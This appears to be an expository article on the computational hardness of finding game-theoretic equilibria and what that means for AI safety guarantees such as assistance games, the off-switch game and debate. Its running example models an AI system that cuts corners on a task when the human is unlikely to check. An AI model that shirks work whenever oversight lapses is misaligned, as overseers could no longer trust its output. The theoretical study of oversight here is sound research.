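# Computational limits on finding equilibria between AI systems and the humans they model

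## Guarantees that hold at equilibrium, and what computing one involves

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of plans, one per participant, in which nobody has a reason to change their plan if the others keep theirs. AI safety researchers have used this idea to argue that an AI system will serve people or cooperate with them. They model an interaction between a human and an AI as a game, work out how the two would play at equilibrium or under the best joint plan, and show that such play has a property people want, such as the AI letting itself be switched off or telling the truth. A claim of this form is an *equilibrium guarantee*.

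The guarantee applies only to players who are already at the equilibrium. It does not specify how they got there, whether by calculation, training or trial and error. Computational complexity theory measures how much work it takes to find an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, concluded that an equilibrium is a credible prediction of what players with limited reasoning will do only if someone can compute it with reasonable effort.

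### The check-or-trust game

Suppose a person gives an AI system a task. The person can check the result, which takes time, or trust it. The AI can follow the instructions or cut corners. In each cell below, the first number is the person's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI complies | AI cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Human checks** | −1, 0 | −1, −3 |
| **Human trusts** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |

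The human loses 1 by checking, whatever the AI does, and loses 4 from an undetected shortcut. The AI gains 1 from an undetected shortcut and loses 3 from one that the human catches. Saying that an AI "gains" need not imply that it wants anything. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a similar game in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, in which one language model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. They call a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour.

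The human's *pure strategies* are checking and trusting, and the AI's are complying and cutting corners. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as checking one time in ten. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and in a *common-payoff* game, both players receive the same amount. Check-or-trust is a *general-sum* game, in which payoffs need not follow either pattern.

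No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here. If the human trusts, the AI does best to cut corners, but if the AI cuts corners, the human does best to check. If the human checks, the AI does best to comply, but if the AI complies, the human does best to trust. The equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and a player mixes only when both actions give it the same expected payoff.

Let *p* be the probability that the human checks and *q* the probability that the AI cuts corners. Checking gives the human −1 and trusting gives −4*q*, and these are equal when *q* = 1/4. Complying gives the AI 0. Cutting corners gives it −3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 4*p*, which is also 0 when *p* = 1/4. The only equilibrium is for the human to check a quarter of the time and the AI to cut corners a quarter of the time. The human's expected payoff is then −1 and the AI's is 0.

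This outcome is not very good, since a shortcut goes unchecked in 3 cases out of 16. If the human trusted and the AI complied, the human would do better and the AI no worse, but this is not an equilibrium because the AI could then gain 1 by cutting corners. An equilibrium is stable, but showing that it is also safe requires a separate proof.

Each player's payoffs determine the other's equilibrium probability. If the penalty for a detected shortcut rises from 3 to 7, cutting corners is worth 1 − 8*p*, so the human checks only one time in eight, while the AI cuts corners exactly as often as before. Game theorists call this the inspection game, usually with police and offenders in the two roles. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the general result that the equilibrium crime rate depends on the cost of inspecting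 and the reward for a catch, but not on the penalty or the criminal's profit. In Agarwal and colleagues' formula, which has the same form, the auditor's equilibrium rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its rewards for a good and a bad verdict. The numbers in the table above (a gain of 1 and a difference of 4) again give one quarter.

Real players will rarely match the equilibrium probabilities exactly, so theorists also use a looser notion. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the human checks with probability 0.2 instead of 0.25, and the AI still cuts corners a quarter of the time. Cutting corners now gives the AI an expected payoff of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while its current mixture gives a quarter of that, 0.05, so it would gain 0.15 by always cutting corners. The human is still indifferent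 and can gain nothing by switching, so the pair of strategies is a 0.15-Nash equilibrium. Payoffs are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each player's payoffs here span 4 units, so ε becomes 0.0375 after rescaling.

That is close to equilibrium in the sense that the AI can gain only 0.15 by deviating. But ε limits only what a player can gain by deviating, and the other player may lose far more. If the AI does deviate, the human's expected payoff falls from −1 to −3.4. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) also caution in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that an approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one.

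### The guarantees

Five families of guarantee rest on reasoning of this kind. In an assistance game the human and the AI receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the best joint plan, which maximises the human's reward, can have the human actively teaching and the AI actively learning. The off-switch game is a small relative of it, for which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved that a robot unsure of what a rational human wants never does worse by leaving its off switch in the human's hands. (For a human who is only boundedly rational, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the robot's uncertainty as a necessary condition.)

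In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The guarantee for programs concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved that two programs will cooperate if each reads the other's source code, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and can search through long enough proofs. The equilibrium is between the people who choose which programs to submit.

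Agreement protocols are rules for exchanging messages. Nayebi (2025) proved in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that rational agents who exchange enough messages will, with high probability, reach nearly the same estimates, even if they start with different beliefs. These agents follow a fixed procedure rather than choosing best responses, so the guarantee requires that both sides can carry out the procedure.

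### Four tasks in one phrase

"At equilibrium, the AI complies" is a short phrase, and it can hide four separate tasks.

An AI can choose the best response to a model it already has of the other player. If it models the human as checking with probability 0.2, it expects a payoff of 0.2 from cutting corners and 0 from complying, so it cuts corners. When the payoffs are given in a table, the AI computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the largest. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) remark in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if designers could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to this task. But the response is only as good as the model, and it treats the other player as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's goals by watching them work, as a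 best response to a human who acts as if no robot existed. That pair of policies is generally not the best one available, because the human could teach the robot instead.

Finding *any* mutually consistent pair is a different problem, because both models have to be right at once. The AI's best strategy depends on the human's, which depends on the AI's. If the players in check-or-trust take turns choosing best responses, they cycle through the four cells forever. Gradual adjustment does not necessarily help either. In the model of Ishikawa and Fontanari, large populations whose members imitate more successful peers orbit the mixed equilibrium without settling on it, and in finite populations everyone eventually ends up playing a pure strategy by chance. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that their mixed equilibrium is in general not a stable attractor. They chose to keep changing the rewards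 during training to hold the models near the aligned, unaudited corner, which is not an equilibrium.

The algebra above avoided the circularity because, with two actions each, it was clear which ones the players would use. With 50 actions each, the equations are still easy to write once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability. But there are about 10^15 possible sets of such actions for each player, and the indifference conditions don't identify the right ones.

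Many games have several equilibria, which adds the problem of finding a good one. Check-or-trust has only one equilibrium, so a game from Hu and colleagues is a better example here. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and each receives 1 point only if they choose the same one. Both choosing the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever lever it is. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both choosing it is still an equilibrium, but not one of the best. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, observe that most work in AI has aimed to compute or learn some equilibrium, not necessarily an optimal one, and that standard learning algorithms tend to end in mutual defection even in repeated games where cooperation is also an equilibrium. How much this matters depends on the wording of the guarantee. The hope for debate covers all Nash equilibria, so any of them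 would be enough. The assistance-game result is about the best joint plan, so it doesn't cover a pair of strategies that are merely best responses to each other.

Even if both sides know every good pair of strategies, they still have to choose the same pair. Two strangers who each pick one of ten identical levers, and score 1 point only if they pick the same one, can expect just 0.1 points because nothing distinguishes one lever from another. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, both can pick it because it is the only one that differs, and they score 0.9. Aiming for one of the other nine yields about 0.11 on average. Finding a best response and coordinating with strangers can also require different choices. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that an agent trained to respond best to a population of separately trained partners would pick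 at random among the levers worth 1, whereas two agents built to coordinate with strangers would both choose the 0.9 lever.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that computing an optimal pair of policies "is not the same as 'solving'" an assistance game, since a real system must also handle coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy. Their optimal pair is the best the human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the reward. The difficulty grows when the players' interests differ, because each may favour a different equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

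### Measuring the cost

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if there are constants *c* and *k* such that, on every input of length *n*, it halts within *c*·*n*^*k* basic steps. This is the usual standard for "efficient" because polynomials grow much more slowly than functions such as *n*!, the number of ways to order *n* things. Roughgarden compares *n*! with 100*n*², which is only 62,500 at *n* = 25, while *n*! exceeds 10^25. Faster machines also help much less when running time grows exponentially. Doubling the computing power lets an algorithm that takes *n*² steps handle inputs about 1.4 times as long in the same time, but lengthens the inputs that a 2^*n*-step algorithm can handle by only one.

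For many problems, checking a proposed answer is easy but finding one seems hard. Suppose a firm with 150 employees wants a committee of fifteen people who all get along. Checking a proposed committee means looking at 105 pairs, while a brute-force search means going through more than 10^15 committees. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

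Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using a *reduction*. A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two fast translations. One turns any instance of A into an instance of B that has a solution exactly when the original does, and the other turns a solution of the B instance back into a solution of the original. Any fast algorithm for B therefore yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one reduces a known hard problem *to* it, not the other way around. An early example from game theory, due to Gale, Kuhn and Tucker, translates any two-player game into a symmetric game whose symmetric equilibria give equilibria of the original. A fast method for finding symmetric equilibria of symmetric games would therefore give a fast method for finding equilibria of all two-player games.

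A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve such a problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, though nobody has disproved it. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is fast in the worst case, but some may still be fast on the inputs that arise in practice. NP-hardness is also a poor fit for problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, so theorists use a separate class called PPAD for some of these.

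All of these definitions refer to the length of the input, which depends on how the game is written down. One option is a *payoff table*, which lists every player's payoff for every combination of pure strategies. The table for check-or-trust has eight numbers. If the AI's task instead has thirty steps, and at each step the AI can cut corners and the human can check, then each player has 2^30 pure strategies, about a billion, and the table has 2^60 cells. A machine that read a billion cells per second would take about 36 years to read it. But the payoffs have a short description, because each is the sum of the payoffs that the small table gives for the individual steps. A *succinct game* is one that a short program or circuit describes in this way, although its full table would be exponentially larger.

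Some succinct games are easy to solve. The thirty-step game splits into thirty copies of check-or-trust, each of which is easy to solve separately. The game no longer splits this way once what happens at one step affects what the players do at the next. If the two players play ten rounds and remember everything, a pure strategy has to name an action for each of 349,525 possible histories. Assistance games and debates also depend on history, since policies and arguments respond to everything that came before.

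Much of the theory of equilibrium computation, including the problem posed by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, concerns games given as payoff tables. If finding an equilibrium is hard for these games, it is also hard for succinct games, in which a program computes the payoffs, because the program can contain the table. Hardness for succinct games does not imply hardness for tables, because an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the table may take exponential time in the length of the program. When an AI system and a person interact over many steps, the table is too large to write down, so the game has to be given as a program.

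## Why finding a Nash equilibrium is hard

Checking a proposed equilibrium of a two-player game is easy when the payoffs are in a table. For each player, one computes what every pure strategy would earn against the other player's mixed strategy and checks whether any would earn more than the player's current strategy. Finding an equilibrium is hard, and complexity theorists measure how hard by comparing it with the problem of reaching the end of a very long path.

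### A path with a known start

The path problem is END-OF-LINE. Its input is two circuits, *S* (successor) and *P* (predecessor), that each map *n*-bit strings to *n*-bit strings. An arrow runs from *x* to a different string *y* when *S*(*x*) = *y* and *P*(*y*) = *x*. The all-zero string is a known start, with an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other endpoint *x*, which can be either the end of a line, where *P*(*S*(*x*)) ≠ *x*, or the start of another line, where *S*(*P*(*x*)) ≠ *x*.

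Here is an instance with three bits.

| *x* | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*(*x*) | 101 | 100 | 111 | 110 | 001 | 011 | 110 | 111 |
| *P*(*x*) | 000 | 100 | 010 | 101 | 001 | 000 | 011 | 010 |

The arrows lead from 000 to 101, then 011, then 110, where the line stops, so 110 is a solution. The strings 010 and 111 are also solutions because they are the two ends of a separate line. The strings 001 and 100 point to each other in a loop, which has no ends, so neither is a solution.

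A solution always exists. Every string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so a walk from 000 can never return to a visited string, which would need an extra arrow in. There are finitely many strings, so the walk must end at a solution. With three bits it ends within seven steps, but with 300 bits it can pass through about 10^90 strings, even if the circuits are small. An algorithm faster than walking would have to use the circuits' internal structure to skip ahead, and it would have to do this for every possible pair of circuits.

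PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE. A problem in PPAD is *PPAD-complete* if END-OF-LINE also reduces to it, which makes the two equally hard up to polynomial factors.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably not NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists. Satisfiability is the NP-complete problem of finding values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. If finding an equilibrium were also NP-complete, formulas could be translated into games so that any equilibrium yielded either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that there is none. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, namely an equilibrium of its game, since anyone could redo the translation, check the equilibrium and read off the verdict. That would make NP equal to co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. *The Complexity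 of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* credits this argument to Nimrod Megiddo. It also applies to other problems in NP that always have a solution, such as factoring a whole number into primes.

### From a game to a line

To show that finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, one has to turn a game into a line whose ends are equilibria. The usual method uses Nash's proof that equilibria exist, which relies on Brouwer's theorem that any continuous function from a solid square or cube to itself leaves at least one point in place.

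Nash's function shifts each player toward actions with higher payoffs. In one version, it adds to each action's probability whatever the player would gain by switching to that action entirely, or zero if switching would not help, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the 0.15-Nash equilibrium of check-or-trust, the human checks with probability 0.2 and the AI cuts corners with probability 0.25. The AI could gain 0.15 by always cutting corners, so the function adds 0.15 to the probability of that action and rescales, which gives 0.40/1.15, or about 0.35. The human cannot gain by switching, so the probability of checking stays at 0.2. At the exact equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching, so the function leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

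To search for such a fixed point, we treat each pair of probabilities as a point in a square and divide the square into a grid of tiny triangles. We colour every corner red, yellow or blue, depending on the direction in which the function moves it. If a triangle has corners of all three colours, the function moves three neighbouring points in conflicting directions. A function that changes gradually can do this only where it hardly moves the points at all, so the corners of that triangle are approximate fixed points and therefore approximate equilibria.

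Sperner's lemma, a result in combinatorics, guarantees that a three-coloured triangle exists, and its proof finds one by walking from triangle to triangle. The colours along the boundary can be arranged so that only one red-yellow edge leads into the square, and the walk starts there. If the third corner of the triangle it enters is blue, the walk ends. If the corner is red or yellow, the triangle has exactly one other red-yellow side, and the walk goes through that side into the next triangle. The walk cannot leave the square or visit a triangle twice, so it ends at a three-coloured triangle. The triangles correspond to the strings in END-OF-LINE, and the rule for crossing them gives both circuits. A grid with 2^20 steps along each side has about two trillion triangles, but naming one takes only 41 bits.

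For two players, an algorithm that Lemke and Howson published in 1964 also follows a path to an exact equilibrium. At an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm waives this condition for one action and moves between pairs of strategies that satisfy it for all the others. Barring ties, each pair has at most two neighbours, so the pairs form paths. The algorithm starts at an artificial endpoint where nobody plays anything, and every other endpoint is an equilibrium.

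### From a line back to a game

This shows only that finding an equilibrium is no harder than END-OF-LINE. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that it is also at least as hard, by turning any given line into a game in which an approximate equilibrium reveals an endpoint of the line. Games are therefore an easy special case only if all of PPAD is easy.

The proof begins by drawing the lines of an END-OF-LINE instance inside a cube. A fine grid fills the cube, and each grid point gets one of four colours, each standing for a direction of movement. Most points have the same background colour. Each string of the instance has its own sites near the edges of the cube, and each arrow becomes a long thin tube in the other three colours that joins the sites of two strings. The four directions cancel out only where all four colours meet, which happens only at the endpoints of lines. This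 gives a continuous function that is easy to compute at any single point, but whose approximate fixed points are the endpoints.

The second stage turns the function into a game with many players, each of whom can "stop" or "go". A player's probability of going represents a number, and the payoffs are chosen so that these numbers satisfy arithmetic equations at equilibrium. Multiplication uses four players, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, the last three of whom go with probabilities *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Player *w* earns 1 for stopping if *x* and *y* both go, and 1 for going if *z* goes. Player *z* earns 1 for doing the opposite of *w*. If *Z* were larger than *XY*, then *w* would always go, so *z* would always stop and *Z* would be 0, a contradiction. If *Z* were smaller than *XY*, then *w* would always stop, so *z* would always go and *Z* would be 1, also a contradiction. So *Z* = *XY* at equilibrium.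 Similar groups of players add, subtract and compare. Linked together, these groups compute the function at the point that three of the players represent, and further payoffs make those three players match the output. An equilibrium of the whole game therefore gives a fixed point of the function.

The gadget that compares two numbers can output anything when they are equal. This is unavoidable, because a perfect comparator could be used to build a game without an equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou work around this problem by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results, which adds a small error.

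The last stage reduces the number of players. A payoff table for 300 players with two actions each would be impossibly large, but each player here interacts with only a few others. So the construction sorts the players into three groups, so that no two members of a group interact directly or with the same third player, and gives each group a "lawyer". A lawyer with *m* clients has 2*m* actions, each pairing a client with either stop or go. The lawyers might neglect their less profitable clients, so they also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors that forces them to give every client equal weight. The result is a three-player game with a manageable payoff table.

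A few months later, Chen and Deng noticed that the construction only multiplies variables by constants, never by each other. Each payoff is then a sum of terms that involve one other player at a time, so a game between two lawyers is enough. This surprised people in the field, and it matters for equilibrium guarantees because one human and one AI system already make a two-player game. The result does not apply to zero-sum games, which linear programming solves efficiently, but general-sum games such as check-or-trust belong to the class it covers.

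*PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) traces the same hardness to a simpler problem, finding consistent values for a logic circuit whose wires may form loops. Some of these circuits, such as three NOT gates in a ring, have no consistent assignment of 0s and 1s. The paper therefore allows a third, "garbage" value. To stop garbage from filling the whole circuit, it adds a gate with two outputs, at least one of which must be a proper bit. Finding consistent values for such circuits is PPAD-complete. The loops make the problem hard, since without them one could evaluate the gates in order. Two players who each respond to the other form a similar loop.

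The original proof covers values of ε that are exponentially small in the size of the game. Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to values that shrink only polynomially, but their result does not cover a fixed ε, such as 0.01, for two-player games.

### Three or more players

Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions of reasonable length. As Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2005) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, this is because the remaining equilibrium conditions are linear once one knows which actions each player uses. With three players, each player's expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities. Solving such equations can require square roots, and some three-player games with rational payoffs have no equilibrium in rational numbers.

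No computer can write out such an equilibrium as a list of fractions, so the PPAD result for three or more players concerns ε-Nash equilibria, which need not be near an exact one. For exact equilibria, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP in 2007. It contains the problems whose answers are exact fixed points of functions built from ordinary arithmetic, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is complete for FIXP. Even getting close to an exact equilibrium appears to be harder than anything in PPAD, because a method for doing so could also decide which of two sums of square roots is larger, a problem not known to be in NP.

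### The evidence that PPAD is hard

Nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because every problem in PPAD becomes easy if P = NP. But PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP, so we have to be a little less confident that PPAD is hard than that P ≠ NP. The evidence that it is hard comes partly from researchers' failure, over decades, to find fast ways to compute equilibria and fixed points, and partly from cryptography.

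Some computations used in cryptography seem to have no shortcut. In iterated squaring, one squares a number modulo a large composite number, squares the result, and so on *T* times. Without the factors of the modulus, nobody knows how to reach the final result much faster than by doing the squarings one after another. Such a computation becomes a line when each stage is a string and each step is an arrow. Each string also needs a short proof that its stage is correct, so that false stages don't create easy endpoints. It must also include some record of earlier stages, so that the predecessor circuit can run the computation backwards. Anyone who can find an endpoint quickly has then either found a shortcut or forged a proof.

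The first construction of this type, by Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen in 2015, needed the very strong assumption that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can learn how they work. Later constructions use more familiar assumptions, such as the hardness of *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when each equation contains a small random error. *Lossy Correlation Intractability and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE* (Jawale and Khurana, 2020) showed that if LWE is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time, then counting the satisfying assignments of a formula reduces to END-OF-LINE. This is compatible with Megiddo's argument because the reduction can have bad endpoints, which correspond to forged proofs, as long as no fast algorithm can find them.

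Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues then showed in 2022 that it is enough for LWE to resist polynomial-time algorithms, if iterated squaring is also hard. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) replaces iterated squaring with a more general assumption about computations that use limited memory. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and lists two other foundations. One is the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a relative of the discrete-logarithm problem. The other, added in 2026, is the *short integer solution* problem (SIS), which asks for a short nonzero vector of whole numbers that a given matrix sends to zero modulo *q*. Solving random instances of SIS is at least as hard as approximately solving certain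 lattice problems in the worst case, a result that *Beyond LWE* (2026) traces to a 1996 paper by Ajtai.

In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (November 2026), Fleming, Göös and colleagues proved without any such assumption that PPAD is hard on average in an idealised setting where everyone can query the same completely random function. In this setting, one can efficiently generate instances that any algorithm making polynomially many queries solves with only negligible probability. Since the setting does not by itself provide public-key encryption, PPAD's hardness may not depend on public-key assumptions. However, real programs use concrete functions rather than random ones, and nobody knows whether one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) are enough to make PPAD hard.

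AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, which raises the question of whether these assumptions still hold. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on lattices. The attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38. It still takes exponential time, and it exploits a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, so it does not carry over to lattice cryptography in general. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their statement, these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, some of which rely on relatives of LWE and SIS.

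Neither announcement reports a break of LWE, SIS, Diffie–Hellman or iterated squaring. They are less reassuring about the last two, which belong to the older, number-theoretic side of cryptography, because the December statement names no affected algorithm and leaves open whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. The hardness results that need only lattice assumptions are therefore safer for now. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 does not settle how hard it is to follow lines, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not directly give a comparably fast way to do so, as Batziou and colleagues explain for a more restricted line problem.

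### Finding an equilibrium with a chosen property

So far the task has been to find any equilibrium, but many guarantees need a particular kind, such as one with a high total payoff or one in which the AI never cuts corners. Such an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. Gilboa and Zemel proved the first of these hardness results in 1989. Conitzer and Sandholm later proved most of them, and several new ones, with a single construction in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*.

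The reduction turns a formula with *n* variables into a two-player game. Each player chooses a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a special action *f*. If both choose literals, each gets 1 unless the literals contradict each other, in which case each loses 2. Choosing a clause catches an assignment that doesn't satisfy the clause, because it pays 2 if the other player's literal is not in the clause and 2 − *n* if it is. Choosing a variable works the same way and catches a player who neglects that variable. Choosing *f* pays 1 against anything except *f* and 0 against itself, while a player who chooses anything else against *f* loses 2.

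Suppose the formula is "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a*)", which is true when *a* is false and *b* is true. If both players name "not *a*" half the time and "*b*" half the time, each gets 1. A player who switches to the clause "(*a* or *b*)" gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 1, so switching gains nothing. If both players mix "*a*" and "*b*" instead, a player who switches to the clause "(not *a*)" gets 2 every time because it contains neither, so the players are not at an equilibrium.

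Every satisfying assignment of the formula gives an equilibrium in which both players get 1. The only other equilibrium is for both to play *f* and get 0. So anyone who can tell whether the game has an equilibrium with a positive total payoff can tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Approximating the best total is no easier. An algorithm that always found an equilibrium with at least 1 per cent of the best possible total payoff would also decide satisfiability, because it could return the equilibrium with payoff 0 only when the formula is unsatisfiable.

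The same game shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, or whether it has one in which a given player never uses a given action. An AI developer might want to answer the second question if the action is cutting corners. These results apply to games written out in full as payoff tables, so the difficulty doesn't come from the game being too large to write down. The results require the players to have different interests in some cells. Assistance games, in which the players share the same payoffs, have separate NP-hardness results.

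### Avoiding only the worst action

Even a much weaker standard than equilibrium can be hard to meet. In *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) require only that no player choose its worst response, meaning an action that is strictly worse for it than every other action, given what the others are doing. They prove that deciding whether such a combination of actions exists is NP-complete, and that finding one is NP-hard.

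The result applies to succinct games with many players, who each have the same fixed number of actions and must use pure strategies. With two actions each, avoiding the worst response is the same as choosing a best one, so the result follows from older work on pure equilibria. The new finding is that the problem is just as hard when each player has, say, a hundred actions and must avoid only the worst one.

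In potential games, a single function tracks what every player gains by changing its action, so players who keep improving must eventually reach a pure Nash equilibrium. Finding one is still complete for PLS, a class like PPAD for problems in which a local search must end.

The problem becomes easy if enough players are allowed to miss the standard. Suppose a fraction α of the players must each choose an action from the top fraction β of their options. Ahunbay and colleagues found that this is tractable for a randomised algorithm when α is below β and NP-hard when α is above β, apart from a narrow gap between the two cases. For example, if the standard is an action in the player's top half, satisfying 60 per cent of the players is NP-hard in general, but satisfying 40 per cent is easy because if everyone picks at random, each player has at least a 50 per cent chance of meeting the standard.

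This result matters little for one person and one AI system with ten actions each, since a computer can check all hundred combinations. It matters more for proposals in which many AI systems and people are supposed to settle on behaviour that each finds at least tolerable.

### Are real games this hard?

All the hardness results above for payoff tables, except those from cryptography, are about the worst case. A game built to simulate a circuit does not look much like a person supervising an AI system, so one might reasonably expect the games people care about to be easier.

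Results on random games support this view. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved in 2005 that a large two-player game with independent random payoffs very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. With 50 actions per player, there are about 1.5 million ways to choose two actions for each, and a computer can try them all. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham found in experiments that searching small sets of actions first worked well on many standard types of game. The Lemke–Howson algorithm also usually finishes quickly in practice.

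Savani and von Stengel constructed two-player games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps, whichever condition it waives at the start. Theorists explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, despite its bad worst case, by showing that a little random noise in the input makes hard problems easy. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that this explanation does not carry over to finding equilibria. If noise changes every payoff by at most σ, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original. A method that was fast on noisy games would therefore quickly find approximate equilibria of the original games, and finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard when ε is polynomially small.

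The cryptographic results weaken the objection further because, if their assumptions hold, one can efficiently generate games that are almost always hard to solve. Still, someone has to generate these games on purpose, and no one has shown that ordinary interactions between people and AI systems resemble them. Independent random payoffs aren't a realistic model of those interactions either.

The worst case hardly matters for a small game that a developer has written down, because the developer can run Lemke–Howson and see whether it finishes. The favourable evidence is much less useful for games with many steps. In the thirty-step version of check-or-trust, each player has about a billion pure strategies. Even if an equilibrium used only two strategies per player, there would be more than 10^35 ways to choose them, so a search over small sets of strategies would have to exploit the structure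 of the game.

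## How close to equilibrium an efficient algorithm can get

An exact equilibrium can require each player to mix over a great many actions. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every two-player game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes over only a few actions, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number available. An algorithm can therefore find an ε-Nash equilibrium by searching through such small mixtures. Nobody has found a much faster method that works for every fixed ε, and there is good evidence that none exists.

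### Searching small mixtures

Suppose each player has *N* actions and payoffs range from 0 to 1. By Nash's theorem, the game has an exact equilibrium in which the first player uses a mixture *x* and the second a mixture *y*. Draw *k* actions at random from *y*, and let *y*′ be the mixture that plays each action with probability equal to the fraction of draws in which it came up. Draw *k* actions from *x* in the same way to get *x*′.

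Each of the first player's actions has an expected payoff against *y*. Against *y*′, the same action earns the average of *k* independent draws with that expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages differ from their expected values, implies that this average is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−*k*ε²/2). The players have 2*N* actions between them, so the probability that at least one of these averages is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4*N*e^(−*k*ε²/2). This is less than 1 when *k* is larger than 2 ln(4*N*)/ε², so at least one possible set of draws gives every action an average within ε/2 of its expected payoff.

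Such a draw is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Let *v* be the first player's payoff at the exact equilibrium. Every action in *x* is a best response to *y*, so it earns *v* against *y*, and no action earns more. Replacing *y* with *y*′ changes each action's payoff by at most ε/2. The actions in *x*′ all come from *x*, so each earns at least *v* − ε/2 against *y*′, and no action earns more than *v* + ε/2. The first player can therefore gain at most ε by switching, and the same argument applies to the second.

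Suppose 100 draws from each player's equilibrium mixture in check-or-trust give 22 checks and 27 shortcuts. The AI could gain about 0.09 by always cutting corners, and the human about 0.06 by always checking. After rescaling, the sampled pair is a 0.022-Nash equilibrium.

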